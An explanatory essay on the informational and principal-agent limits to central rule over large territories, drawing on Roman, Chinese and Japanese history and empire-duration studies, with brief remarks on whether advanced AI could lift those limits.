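# Why central rule over large territories has been hard to sustain, and whether advanced AI changes that

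## What a distant ruler must know, decide and enforce

Centralisation means moving decisions from local office-holders to one ruler, one ruling body or one headquarters. Rulers of large territories have often wanted more of it than they could manage. To make decisions for a distant province, a ruler has to learn what is happening there, choose what to do, and get people he may never meet to do it. News alone could take weeks to arrive. After the emperor Nero died just outside Rome on 9 June 68, officials in Egypt, one of the empire's richest provinces, kept acting in his name until the news reached them. People in Alexandria, the province's chief city, knew by 6 July, 27 days later, that Galba had replaced him.

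Historians can tell when news of a new emperor reached Egypt because scribes there dated documents by the reigning emperor, and thousands of those documents survive. *Communication-speed and contact by sea in the Roman empire* (Duncan-Jones, 1990) compares the dates when the name changed with the fastest recorded voyages to Alexandria, which took nine days from Puteoli, on the Bay of Naples, and six or seven from Sicily. Even urgent news usually took much longer. Most of it seems to have gone by merchant ship, so it arrived soonest when an emperor died close to one of the year's two main sailings (Duncan-Jones, 1990, *Introduction* to the same book).

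ORBIS, a computer model of Roman roads, rivers and sea lanes built at Stanford University, estimates how long journeys took. Scheidel (2013), in *The shape of the Roman world*, used it, assuming that couriers of the imperial post covered 67 kilometres a day, the middle of the usual estimates. At that pace, a message from a garrison 2,000 kilometres from Rome by road took 30 days to reach the capital, and the reply took another 30. The fastest July journey between Rome and London took 27 days, according to Live Science's *New Interactive Map Calculates Travel Times in Ancient Rome*. Soldiers were slower. The legions in Europe were five to eleven weeks' march from Rome, and those in Asia were sixteen to nineteen weeks away if they kept to the roads. Scheidel, Meeks and Weiland (2012), in *ORBIS*, warn that these figures are averages over many simulated trips, so a particular courier may have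 been faster or slower. Flohr (2020), in *Information Landscapes and Economic Practice in the Roman World*, objects that the model leaves out the clustering of towns. News passed easily between neighbouring towns in central Italy or around Carthage and much less easily in thinly settled country, so one place could be much better informed than another equally far from Rome.

### Four limits

Information delay is the time a report needs to reach the centre plus the time an order needs to come back. The Alexandrian figure covers only the outward voyage from Rome, which was the easier half. Ancient Ports Antiques' *Modelling Mediterranean ancient sailing routes* explains that ships had north-westerly winds behind them all the way to Egypt and had to work against them on the way home. A governor of Egypt who saw a riot starting therefore had to act before he could get instructions from Rome. Speed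 was also hard to combine with detail. In the ninth century a chain of Byzantine beacons carried warnings 720 kilometres to Constantinople, but *Or, Why wasn't the Telegraph Invented Earlier?* recounts that it could send only those on a list agreed in advance. The emperor Augustus gave up some speed to get more detail. He replaced relays of riders with one man who carried the message the whole way, so that the palace could question him, according to History of Information's *The Cursus publicus*.

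Processing capacity is how much information a decision-maker can read, weigh and act on in a given time. Faster post doesn't help a ruler who already receives more letters than he can deal with. The emperor Trajan had to decide whether one town in Asia Minor could form a fire brigade of 150 men, because his governor there, Pliny the Younger, had written to ask. (He refused, fearing that the firemen would turn into a political club.) In "A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice" (1955), the economist Herbert Simon argued that people lack the time and computing power to work out where every option would lead and pick the best, as economists had assumed they did. Instead, they look at options one after another and stop at the first that is good enough. This condition is called bounded rationality. *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that even if every relevant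 fact about a medium-sized business reached headquarters, no human brain could analyse them all. A ruler with more information than he can process falls back on precedent, or on secretaries who choose which letters he sees and become powerful as a result.

Some facts never reach the capital because nobody writes them down. Dispersed knowledge is knowledge of local circumstances that is spread across many people, some of it hard to put into words. A villager knows which fields flood in a wet spring, while the register in the capital records only their size. Friedrich Hayek based "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) on this point. He was arguing against economists who thought a planning board could run an economy, but his reasoning applies to any central authority.

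Hayek argued that the difficulty of central planning lies in gathering knowledge rather than in calculation. If somebody had all the data on what people want and what resources exist, finding the best use of those resources would be a matter of logic. But the data are scattered among millions of people, and much of what matters is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which ship is about to sail half empty or which surplus stock could tide a town over a shortage. These facts change from day to day, and a statistical office has to lump together things that differ in place or quality, which discards details that local decisions depend on. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide, using prices to learn what they need to know about the rest of the world. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people who use tin economise on it without having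 to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

A ruler can leave the grain trade to merchants and prices, but a governor can't learn from prices whether the next province is about to revolt or where the emperor will want his troops. There is a case for coordinating from the centre when local decisions depend on one another. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that a hub needs only one link to each local unit, whereas *n* units linked directly to each other need *n*(*n* − 1) links. For forty provinces, that is 40 links against 1,560.

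The remaining limit is the principal–agent problem, which is the difficulty a ruler (the principal) has in making officials (his agents) serve his aims when he cannot fully observe them. If a governor sends less tax than last year, the ruler cannot tell from the sum whether the harvest was bad or the governor kept the difference. Monitoring, meaning the ways a ruler checks what officials or subjects do, reduces this uncertainty. In Roman Egypt, Bagnall (2014) writes, censuses of people, animals and property let officials at every level work out how much tax was due, and they could compare this with what collectors brought in. But the check was only as reliable as the census, which officials also ran. The principal–agent problem is distinct from Hayek's. Officials may choose to hide what they know, which honesty would solve, but even an honest official may be unable to explain what he knows.

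### Control loss

A ruler's orders usually pass through several layers of officials before anyone acts on them. Gordon Tullock, in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), and Oliver Williamson, in "Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size" (1967), studied what happens to orders along the way. Each official has to interpret the order for the next. Some misunderstand it, some bend it towards their own interests, and the errors accumulate. Williamson illustrated this with an example from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which eighteen people in turn redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous person's version, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. The share of the ruler's intention lost in this way is called control loss. Tullock thought that in a large enough bureaucracy, much of what junior officials did would have no connection with the wishes of the people at the top,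 and he called this "bureaucratic free enterprise".

Suppose each hand-off preserves 90% of an intention. Two hand-offs leave 81% (90% of 90%), three leave 73%, and six leave 53%.

A larger realm needs more hand-offs because one superior can supervise only a limited number of subordinates, called the span of control. With a span of ten, a ruler directs ten governors, who together direct a hundred district heads, who together direct a thousand local officials. That makes three hand-offs, and a realm that needs a million local officials needs six.

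| Hand-offs | Local officials reached (span of ten) | Intention left if each hand-off preserves 95% | If 90% | If 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 86% | 73% | 51% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 74% | 53% | 26% |

Williamson put the same reasoning into a formula. Write *s* for the span, *a* for the share preserved at each hand-off and *h* for the number of hand-offs. The hierarchy has *s*^*h* people at the bottom, and the equivalent of (*a* × *s*)^*h* of them do what the ruler wanted. With a span of ten and 90% preserved, six hand-offs give 9^6, or about 531,000 effective officials out of a million. A bigger realm still gets more done in total, but less for each salary it pays. Williamson also assumed that pay rises with every step up the hierarchy, so at some size another layer costs more than it brings in.

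These losses limit the size of a territory less than they may seem to. Having ten times as many local officials adds only one hand-off, and a ruler can reduce the number of hand-offs by having each superior supervise more people. If each supervises 32, four hand-offs reach a million officials and 66% of the intention survives, although a superior with 32 subordinates sees less of each, so the 90% retained at each hand-off may not hold. The 90% figure is only illustrative. Losses need not compound so steadily either, since a capable official can work out what a garbled order meant and a ruler can send it again. The table also suggests that the quality of each hand-off may matter as much as the number of them, since three hand-offs at 80% lose about as much as six at 90%.

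Reports reach a ruler through the same offices that pass his orders down. Suppose three hand-offs separate him from a village, and each preserves 90% of the message. He receives about 73% of what the village could tell him, and the village receives about 73% of what he decides based on that report. If the two losses simply multiply, which is a crude assumption, about 53% survives the round trip.

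### The usual remedies

A ruler can deal with delay, dispersed knowledge and having too many decisions to make by delegating. He appoints a governor, gives him general instructions and lets him decide. But the governor then acquires soldiers, money and friends of his own. Galba had governed part of Spain for Nero for about eight years when he rebelled against him.

Rotating officials keeps them from forming lasting local ties, but it also removes them about the time they have learned the province and gives them a reason to enrich themselves quickly before they leave. The emperor Tiberius left governors in office for unusually long periods. The historian Josephus has him defend this with a fable in which a wounded man asks a passer-by not to brush the flies from his sores, because these flies are already full and new ones would come hungry.

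A ruler can send inspectors to check on a governor, but he cannot observe the inspectors any better than he could observe the governor. Rome used soldiers called *frumentarii*, whose original work concerned the grain supply, as couriers and informers. The emperor Diocletian disbanded them, and the historian Aurelius Victor accuses them of inventing charges of sedition and using those charges to plunder the provinces.

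The last common device is a parallel channel, in which two officials report separately on the same place. Roman emperors gave many provinces a financial officer, the procurator, who answered directly to the emperor and not to the governor. After Boudica's revolt in Britain, about the year 61, the procurator Classicianus wrote to Rome that the fighting would not end until Nero replaced the governor, Suetonius Paulinus. Tacitus, who tells the story, attributed this to a personal grudge. Nero could not judge from Rome which of them to believe, so he sent a third man, the freedman Polyclitus, to investigate. A second channel makes it harder for one official to hide the truth, unless the two collude. It also uses up more of the ruler's capacity to process information, because the centre has twice as much to read and must settle disputes between the officials.

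### Governing well and lasting long

A centre's capacity to govern is its ability to raise taxes, enforce rules and supply public goods. Durability is how long its rule lasts, and a centre can have one without the other. After Nero's death, four men held the title of emperor within about a year and a half, while Egyptian scribes went on dating documents and changed only the emperor's name. A working administration will serve a usurper as readily as the ruler who built it, which gives rivals a reason to fight for control of it. A ruler may also sacrifice capacity for safety by keeping his governors too weak to rebel, which leaves them too weak to deal with an invasion.

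The danger was greatest when power changed hands. The risk that power or policy changes when a ruler dies or leaves is called the succession problem. *How Did the Romans Respond to the Deaths of their Emperors?*, published by Aspects of History, quotes the contemporary writer Philo, who said that people in the eastern provinces imagined war, famine and enslavement when Caligula fell ill in the autumn of 37. Slow news could also help decide who ruled next. The article recounts an allegation that Trajan's wife and the commander of his guard hid his death for days so that Hadrian's adoption as heir would be announced first.

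Distance had some effect on how long Roman rule held together. Scheidel found that the border of 395 between the western and eastern halves of the empire ran almost exactly where travel times from Milan and from Constantinople were equal, and that in later centuries each half lost its remotest territories first. But he also found that the western half was no more spread out than the eastern. Cádiz was as far from Milan as Alexandria was from Constantinople. The western empire still fell in the fifth century, while the eastern one lasted, much reduced, until 1453, a difference too large for travel time to explain.

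In *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy*, Brynjolfsson and Benzell (2018) argued that dispersed information and limited human brains had always forced leaders to delegate, which capped how much power any one leader could hold. Advanced AI might remove that cap by gathering local knowledge, reading every report and watching every official, so that a centre could govern a large territory nearly as well as a small one. It might also make central rule last longer, because the ruler would depend on fewer people who could deceive him or turn against him.

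## How large and how lasting empires and dictatorships have been

If slow messages and overworked officials limited how much a ruler could hold, empires should have grown when communication or administration improved. In *Size and duration of empires*, the political scientist Rein Taagepera (1978) measured the land area of more than a hundred empires and states on maps in historical atlases, with an expected error of about 10%. He defined an empire as any large sovereign state whose parts were not sovereign. These are his figures for the largest state in the world at various dates, each also given as a share of the world's land outside Antarctica.

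| Date | Largest state | Area (million km²) | Share of land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2500 BC | Egypt | 0.4 | 0.3% |
| 650 BC | Assyria | 1.0 | 0.8% |
| 500 BC | Persia | 5.5 | 4% |
| AD 100 | Han China | 6.5 | 5% |
| 750 | Islamic Caliphate | 11 | 8% |
| 1200 | Jurchen empire (northern China) | 2.3 | 2% |
| 1300 | Mongol Empire | 24 | 18% |
| 1925 | British Empire | 34 | 26% |
| 1975 | Soviet Union | 22.5 | 17% |

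### Three jumps in size

Taagepera linked the first jump in the size of states, around 2800 BC, to the growth of cities, from which rulers could direct the surrounding country. But these rulers had no reliable way to give governors power and later take it back, and governors they did not supervise closely tended to become independent princes. For the next two thousand years no state grew much beyond 1.3 million square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of about 650 kilometres. A rider without fresh horses covered at most 100 kilometres a day, so Taagepera concluded that central control weakened where a message took more than a week to arrive.

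The second jump came between 700 and 500 BC, when the Medes and then the Persians built empires several times larger than any before. A circular empire of 5 million square kilometres would extend about 1,300 kilometres from its centre. Persian relay stations sped up the post, but Taagepera thought this explained only part of the increase. He thought the Persians must also have learned to control provinces more days away, and suggested that they did so by appointing governors whom the king could dismiss. Rome later kept garrisons a month from the capital by courier, more than four times Taagepera's one-week limit.

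In his summary, Taagepera attributes the third jump, around 1600, to faster communication, but in the body of the article he writes that European states expanded overseas because their technology had pulled far ahead of that of the people they conquered, and that long-distance messages hardly sped up until the telegraph. The telegraph cut worldwide communication from months to hours, which may have helped large states stay large. Taagepera was unsure that the jump around 1600 was real. *From Populations to Empires and the Role of Technology*, a chapter in his 2024 book with Miroslav Nemčok, follows a scheme in which the last phase starts in 1800 instead.

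With only three jumps, it is hard to separate the effect of faster messages from the effects of weapons, ships, wealth and everything else that changed in the same centuries. The Mongols also fit poorly with any simple link between technology and size. They ruled more land than the Soviet Union later did, using methods that Taagepera considered no better than Persia's, but their empire broke up about a century after Genghis Khan united Mongolia.

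The early figures are also open to dispute. Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) points out that Taagepera relied on scholarship from the 1970s and earlier. In *A Correction on Lists of Empires*, the same blogger doubts that the Median empire, which Taagepera lists as the world's largest in 600 BC, belongs in such lists. The second jump still appears without the Median empire, since Taagepera puts Persia at 2.5 million square kilometres by 550 BC and more than twice that fifty years later.

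Area is a poor guide to how much a ruler had to govern, because much of the land in the largest empires was steppe, desert or tundra. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, therefore counted people as well. He calculated an "effective number" of states that gives more weight to the large ones:

*N* = *A*² ÷ (*A*₁² + *A*₂² + …)

Here *A* is the world's total land or population, and *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on are the amounts each state holds. *N* is 3 for three equal states, and also for four states holding 45%, 29%, 21% and 5% of the total. A lower *N* means fewer states hold most of the total.

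Measured by area, *N* fell from perhaps a million before the first Egyptian kingdoms to 24 in 1995. Measured by population, it had already fallen to about 5 by AD 100 and has shown no lasting trend since. It was about 5 again in the nineteenth century and 15 in 1995. The jump of 1600 doesn't appear in the population figures. The largest modern states govern far more people than Han China did because the world's population has grown, but they don't govern a growing share of it.

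### Record-keeping and growth

Taagepera's maps show how far a state reached but not how it handled information. In *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) looked for a connection between the two. They used Seshat, a databank that records features of past societies century by century. Their sample covers 285 societies in 30 regions, from Neolithic villages to empires, and ends just before each region industrialised.

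An earlier team had condensed 51 variables into nine measures. Four describe scale: population, territory, the size of the capital and the number of levels in the hierarchy. The other five cover writing, kinds of text, money, government and infrastructure. Shin and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, which combines many measures into a few scores that capture as much of the variation as possible. The first score captures 77% of the variation and rises with all nine measures, so it serves as a rough index of overall complexity.

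The second score captures only 6% of the variation, but it separates a society's scale from its record-keeping. Writing (weight +0.31), money (+0.28) and texts (+0.24) raise it, while territory (−0.35), the capital's population (−0.27) and total population (−0.25) lower it. The score therefore falls when a society grows faster than its record-keeping improves, and rises when record-keeping catches up.

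As societies became more complex, this second score on average fell, then rose, then fell again. Shin and colleagues call the first turning point the Scale Threshold and the second the Information Threshold. Between the two, societies mainly improved their writing, texts and money, which suggests that poor records had begun to hold back their growth. After the second, they mainly grew in scale again. The Kansai region of Japan crossed the Information Threshold between about 400 and 500. By 600 it had a national treasury and was adopting Chinese script and tax methods.

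This fits the idea that processing capacity limits size, although the order of events does not prove that better records caused the later growth. Shin and colleagues found the turning points by inspecting graphs and warn that the database is still quite small. The Inca, who kept records on knotted cords called quipu, are a partial exception. They passed the Information Threshold on the complexity index despite a very low score for record-keeping, and by Taagepera's measurements they ruled about 2 million square kilometres.

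Both thresholds also come very early in history. Susiana, in what is now Iran, was near the second about 3000 BC, before any of the empires in the table above. The Seshat data therefore cannot show whether the telegraph or the computer started another round of growth.

### Whether old empires are more likely to fall

Empires grew larger over time, but they did not last longer. Taagepera counted the years that each held more than half of its stable maximum area. For 78 large states that had ended, the median was 130 years, and it showed no tendency to rise or fall over five millennia. Only sixteen lasted 300 years or more, and durability did not seem to depend on size.

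Empires that expanded slowly tended to last somewhat longer. An empire's duration in years was roughly 25√*R*, where *R* is the number of years it took to grow from 20% to 80% of its full size. An empire that took 25 years would last about 125, and one that took 100 years would last about 250. The correlation was weak, so the formula is a poor predictor of how long any single empire lasted.

These durations are based on territory, regardless of who governed it. Taagepera counts tsarist Russia, the Soviet Union and the Russian Federation as one continuous state, even though revolutionaries overthrew the government in 1917. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) uses a different list, which counts Rome and Byzantium as one empire but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one. Dating the end of the Roman Empire to 1453 rather than 476 adds nearly a thousand years to its lifespan.

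Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found that the lifespans of 41 of Taagepera's empires, dating from 3000 BC to AD 600, fitted an exponential distribution. This is the pattern expected if the risk of collapse stays the same every year, so an empire that had stood for three centuries would be as likely to collapse in the next year as a new one. The mean lifespan was about 220 years, which gives an empire of any age an e^(−*t*/220) chance of lasting another *t* years, or 63% for another century.

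Ciliberti found the same pattern among 168 empires, with a mean lifespan of 298 years, which raises an empire's chance of lasting another century to 71%. His statistical test did not reject the exponential curve, but he had fitted the curve to the same data, which makes the test easier to pass.

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues found instead that a state's risk of ending rose during its first two centuries and then stayed high. This main result, quoted on the website Resilience, held in both of the databases they used. They studied 324 pre-modern states across five millennia using survival analysis, a method common in research on human ageing, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). One of the researchers, the archaeologist Tim Kohler, argued that droughts and other disasters were often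 only triggers, and that their effect depended on the condition of the society they struck.

Suppose, for comparison, that the risk climbs steadily from 0.1% a year at founding to 0.7% at age 200 and then stays there. The shape of this curve comes from Scheffer and colleagues, but the rates are illustrative. These rates give a mean lifespan of about 216 years, close to Arbesman's. A century-old empire's risk would rise from 0.4% to 0.7% a year over the next hundred years, averaging 0.55%, so its chance of surviving that century would be e^(−0.55), or 58%.

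| Age of the empire | Chance of another century if risk is constant | If risk rises until age 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly founded | 63% | 78% |
| 100 years | 63% | 58% |
| 200 years or more | 63% | 50% |

Scheffer and colleagues had about eight times as many cases as Arbesman, so their result is the better guide. But missing states could have produced some of the rise in risk with age that they found. If the risk of collapse were constant and states lasted 220 years on average, about 13% would end within thirty years of their founding. Those states are the most likely to leave few records. If historians have overlooked many of them, the early risk looks too low, the average lifespan looks too long, and collapse seems to become more likely with age even if it doesn't.

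Neither study found that empires become safer as they age. Ciliberti suggests this is because an empire competes with neighbours who are also adapting, so past success gives it no lasting protection.

### How rulers lose power

Rulers usually lasted a much shorter time than their states. Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow* describes his study, with Estate Khmaladze and Ray Brownrigg, of Chinese emperors from 221 BC to 1911. The emperors' reigns ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years, so an emperor who had ruled for twenty years had a 50% chance of ruling for another ten, the same as a new emperor.

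In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 dictators who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Government insiders, including soldiers and members of the security forces, removed 205 of them, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed the other 16.

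These percentages exclude dictators who died naturally or left under their own regime's rules, so insiders accounted for less than 68% of all departures, but they still removed more than six times as many dictators as popular uprisings did. Svolik concluded that a dictator's main problem is usually sharing power with the people around him.

A ruler who never aged would still face those people. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman list human immortality among the developments that could help keep a society's values fixed for a very long time. But they also report the researcher Anders Sandberg's estimate that ending ageing would lengthen the average dictator's rule by only about four years.

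The gain could be this small if most dictators lose office for reasons other than ageing. Suppose dictators rule for ten years on average and face a constant 10% risk of losing office each year from all causes. Raising the average to fourteen years would require lowering that risk to about 7%. Ageing would then account for about three in ten departures.

Rulers vary widely around this average. Stalin, Mao and Franco stayed in power until they died of natural causes, so ageing limited their rule far more than that of a dictator whose generals removed him in his third year. A ruler who did not age and had cut his yearly risk of removal to 1% would rule for a century on average.

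## Qing China and Tokugawa Japan: the same kind of government at two sizes

Empires from different millennia differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much their size mattered. China under the Qing dynasty (1644–1911) and Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns (1600–1868) were more alike. Both lived mainly from small rice farms, and both had stable governments that followed the Confucian teaching that a ruler should treat his subjects kindly. The shoguns borrowed from Chinese administrative codes, and living standards in the two countries seem to have been similar. But China taxed much less, and in *Asia’s little divergence* the economists Sng and Moriguchi (2014) say they think the main reason was its size. They estimate that the Qing state collected at most 2% of national income in tax on the eve of the Opium War of 1839–42, while the shogun collected more than 15% on his own lands.

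The shogun, Japan's military ruler, directly governed a domain with only 15% of the country's farmland. About 260 lords, called daimyo, ran the rest and kept the taxes. The shogun controlled them by making them spend every other year in his capital, Edo (now Tokyo), and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages when they went home. Because he did not govern their lands himself, Sng and Moriguchi compare only his own domain with China proper, the eighteen provinces south of the Great Wall where 98% of the empire's people lived. China proper was almost 90 times as large as the shogun's domain.

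| | China proper | Shogun's domain |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent message | Beijing to Shanghai (1,000 km), up to 10 days | Edo to Osaka (520 km), 4 days |
| Layers of government | 4 | 2 |
| Local magistrates | About 1,500 | 40–50 |
| People per magistrate | 100,000 in 1700, 300,000 in 1850 | 50,000–100,000 |

Couriers travelled at similar speeds in the two countries, and a message from Beijing to Shanghai took only two and a half times as long as one from Edo to Osaka. The number of officials differed far more. The shogun's magistrates reported directly to his cabinet, whereas a Chinese magistrate's reports went through a prefecture and then a province, and the central government lost some control at each step.

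### Watching the magistrates

Magistrates in both countries collected taxes and settled disputes. Both governments moved them from place to place and checked on them in much the same ways. Senior officials reviewed every Chinese magistrate once every three years, and the shogun's finance office audited his magistrates. Both rulers also sent out censors, inspectors who reported outside the ordinary hierarchy. China had only 56 censors attached to the provinces, or one for every 27 counties.

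Rulers in both countries also invited complaints from the public. The shogun set up petition boxes in the main cities in 1720. His officials investigated each petition and punished people who made false claims. The system lasted as long as the shogunate did. In China, the Qianlong emperor (1736–95) and his successor Jiaqing encouraged petitions but soon changed their minds, because far more arrived than anyone could check. Some petitioners killed themselves outside the palace gates to get the emperor's attention.

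China's variety made theft harder to spot. Japanese lords assessed land in rice, while Chinese peasants paid in silver, copper coins or local grain, at exchange rates the magistrate set. A high rate might reflect local prices, or the magistrate might be pocketing the difference. In the 1840s, the scholar Feng Guifen saw commoners pay up to 16,000 copper coins for a measure of rice they owed in tax, when the market price was below 3,000. Well-connected families paid the market price, according to *Size and Dynastic Decline*, a 2011 draft by Sng.

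### Why a ruler might keep taxes low

The published version of that article, *Size and dynastic decline* (Sng 2014), argues that a ruler who cannot watch his officials has to tax lightly. An official can demand more than the legal tax and keep the extra. A ruler with many regions can audit only a small share of them, so his officials take more. Peasants revolt if tax and extortion together exceed what they will bear. A revolt hurts a ruler who hopes to leave the throne to his son much more than it hurts an official who will soon move elsewhere, so the ruler lowers the legal tax to leave room for the theft he cannot prevent.

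Sng and Moriguchi put this into a model. Write *Y* for a region's output and *θ* for the share of it that the official extorts. He gains *θY*, but he risks a fine *X*. The chance that he pays it is *A*, the probability of an audit, times the probability that the audit catches him, which rises with the amount he takes. If that second probability is *θ*², an example they suggest, the official does best by taking

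*θ* = *Y* ÷ (2*AX*)

If peasants will bear a total rate *r*, the ruler can set a tax rate of *r* − *θ*. As an illustration, suppose *r* is 40% and *AX* is 500 in a small realm. In a large realm audits are half as likely, so *AX* is 250.

| Output of a region | Tax rate, small realm | Revenue, small realm | Tax rate, large realm | Revenue, large realm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35% | 17.5 | 30% | 15 |
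| 100 | 30% | 30 | 20% | 20 |
| 150 | 25% | 37.5 | 10% | 15 |
| 200 | 20% | 40 | 0% | 0 |

Economic growth gives the ruler more to tax but also officials more to steal. In the large realm, revenue rises until a region produces 100, then falls as the region gets richer. In the small realm, revenue doesn't peak until a region produces 200.

This result depends on the fine staying the same while output grows. If the ruler raised fines in line with output, officials would take a constant share and growth would always increase his revenue. According to Sng's draft, he might not be able to do this, because audits sometimes convict innocent people and very heavy punishments would therefore drive honest officials out of the service. Higher salaries are an expensive alternative. An official who can steal $1,000 with a one-in-five chance of losing his job will stay honest only if his salary is more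 than $4,000, so the ruler saves money by tolerating the theft.

The ruler in the model also pays for things that protect his future revenue, such as flood defences and grain stores. He spends less on each region of a large realm because each will bring him less revenue. A small realm's population grows until incomes are too low for it to grow further, and revenue settles at a steady level. In a large realm, the ruler may run out of money before the population stops growing, so a dynasty can go bankrupt because of the peace and prosperity it brought.

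### Taxes and offices by distance

If officials far from the capital were harder to watch, we would expect the state to have taxed remote areas less and put fewer offices there. Sng tested this in the draft with data on Chinese prefectures around 1820, measuring their distance from Beijing mainly along the imperial post routes. Allowing for population density, land tax per head and the number of counties in a given area both fell with distance, and both results were statistically significant at the 1% level. The county result held when he left out prefectures more than 2,000 kilometres away. Distance from Kaifeng or Nanjing, which had been capitals under earlier dynasties, had no clear effect, so the Qing probably had not simply kept offices where earlier dynasties had put them.

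The abstract of the published article also reports that the state taxed and administered regions far from Beijing especially lightly. This pattern fits the theory, but it could have other causes. The court and many of its troops were in and around Beijing, so the state had more to pay for there and more reason to keep order.

Within Japan, Sng and Moriguchi put the average tax rate at 34% in the shogun's domain, 40% in Choshu and 50–55% in Aizu. Choshu and Aizu were both smaller than the shogun's domain. These official rates overstate what peasants paid, but lords assessed taxes in similar ways, so the ranking may still hold.

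### Revenue as China grew

China's population rose from less than 150 million in 1650 to more than 400 million in 1850. Sng estimated that the state's tax revenue could have fed and clothed 9.6% of the population in 1685, 5.4% in 1753 and 2.3% in 1848. Total revenue, adjusted for prices, also fell after the early eighteenth century, while the economy was still growing.

Revenue fell partly because the land tax was a fixed sum of silver for each plot, so inflation reduced its value. But revenue kept falling when prices fell, because the court began to waive taxes. It waived about 14% of the land tax in 1812 and again in 1848. The court had also given up some revenue earlier because it distrusted officials. In the 1730s, it stopped rewarding them for reporting newly cleared farmland, since some had invented fields to please the emperor and peasants had to pay tax on land that didn't exist.

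The shogun's revenue followed Japan's population, which grew from 12 million in 1600 to about 30 million in the early 1700s and then stayed there until 1850. This agrees with the model, but it is a weak test of whether growth would eventually have hurt the shogun too, because Japan's population stopped growing just when China's revenue started to fall.

The estimates of 2% and 15% are also rough. Sng and Moriguchi assumed that people earned only enough to live on, which makes both percentages too high. They counted only the land tax for the shogun but included other taxes for China, which makes the gap look smaller than it was. The economist Stephen Broadberry's income estimates narrow the gap further. With those, the shogun's share of income was 1.6 times China's in 1700 and 3.9 times by 1850, so the gap still widened.

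### What officials took and what the state provided

Estimates of corruption are less reliable, because people who take bribes rarely record them. One historian estimated that a typical Chinese magistrate in the early nineteenth century illegally collected 30,000 taels of silver a year. For 1,500 magistrates, that comes to 45 million taels, more than the 40 million that reached the treasury. Another estimate puts corruption at over 20% of China's farm output in 1850. In Japan, the magistrate Teranishi Takamoto calculated in the 1790s that villagers spent about 1% of output on bribing and entertaining officials. He may have understated the misconduct of his own profession, but even in one of the worst cases the shogunate prosecuted, bribes came to 12.8% of a village's output.

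Adding tax to corruption gives about 22% for China and 16% or 17% for Japan. These sums are crude because one share is of national income and the other of farm output. Still, peasants in the two countries may have paid fairly similar totals, as the model assumes, with most of the money going to officials in China and to the ruler in Japan.

Sng and Moriguchi also compared what the two states provided in return.

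| | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Copper coins minted per person each year | 15 (1756–65) | 35 (1764–88) |
| Trunk roads per 100 km² | 0.26 km | 0.51 km |
| Forest | Nearly halved in the southern region of Lingnan, 1700–1850 | Down 6%, 1600–1850 |
| Emergency grain per person, 1751 | 24 days' food | 14 days' food |
| Emergency grain per person, 1843 | 11 days' food | 17 days' food |

The grain figures count a koku, about 180 litres of rice, as a year's food for one man, and the Japanese figures cover only the shogun's domain. The grain figures are the most useful evidence in the table because China started ahead and then fell behind, as the model predicts for a growing empire. The other rows show a gap but don't show that size caused it. For example, China had great navigable rivers, so it may have needed fewer roads.

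Corruption was one cause of the decline in grain stores. In 1792, the Qianlong emperor ordered the governor-general of Zhili to feed famine victims and discovered that the province had much less grain than its officials had reported. The number of granaries the emperor had to check might explain why he was deceived, but distance can't, because Zhili is the province around Beijing.

### War, benevolence and inherited taxes

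Historians have usually given two other reasons for China's low taxes. European rulers raised taxes to fight their neighbours, while China had no rival state of similar strength close by. Qing emperors also said that a benevolent ruler should tax lightly. Sng and Moriguchi answer that Japan's taxes should then have been low too, because Japan had the same Confucian ideal and even less war. Japan saw no major fighting for two centuries after a rebellion in 1637–38, while China faced military threats from Inner Asia.

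Sng adds that Qing emperors may have been benevolent out of necessity, to avoid a revolt. The previous dynasty, the Ming, raised the land tax three times in less than thirty years, and a peasant uprising overthrew it in 1644. The increases were moderate on average but fell mostly on the poor.

The reply about war is weaker than it looks, because Japan's lords had fought each other for more than a century before the Tokugawa peace and may have kept the high taxes they introduced then. They also had a large hereditary class of warriors to support. Tax collection differed too. Japanese lords taxed each village as a unit and left its leaders to divide the bill, so officials had little contact with individual peasants. China had used a similar system under the Ming, but it broke down when people moved to the empire's inner frontiers and left their neighbours to cover their share. China's size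 may have contributed to that failure, but by giving people room to move rather than by making magistrates hard to audit. A comparison of only two countries cannot show how much each of these differences mattered.

### A ruler who may prefer not to know

In these models, an emperor would welcome a better way of watching his officials, but *The paradox of power* (Ma and Rubin, 2019) argues that he might turn it down. No court will stop an absolute ruler from seizing anything he can see. His officials know this, so a promise of high pay is worth little to them.

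Suppose an official could earn 300 taels a year in another job, and dismissing him would cost the emperor 100 taels in disruption and in finding a replacement. The emperor offers him 500. Once the official has the money, the emperor would gain by dismissing him and taking it, so the official has no reason to trust the offer. The emperor would gain by seizing any income he can see above 100 taels, and the official won't serve for that little. He will serve if he can collect unofficial fees that the emperor doesn't see. The emperor therefore pays little, asks for little tax and lets the official keep the fees. In the 2018 version of Ma and Rubin's paper, an absolute ruler may refuse to monitor officials even when monitoring costs nothing. A system that audited every magistrate automatically would be useless to him unless he could also commit to not seizing the income it revealed. A ruler who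 is legally barred from seizing salaries can pay officials well, watch them closely and collect more tax.

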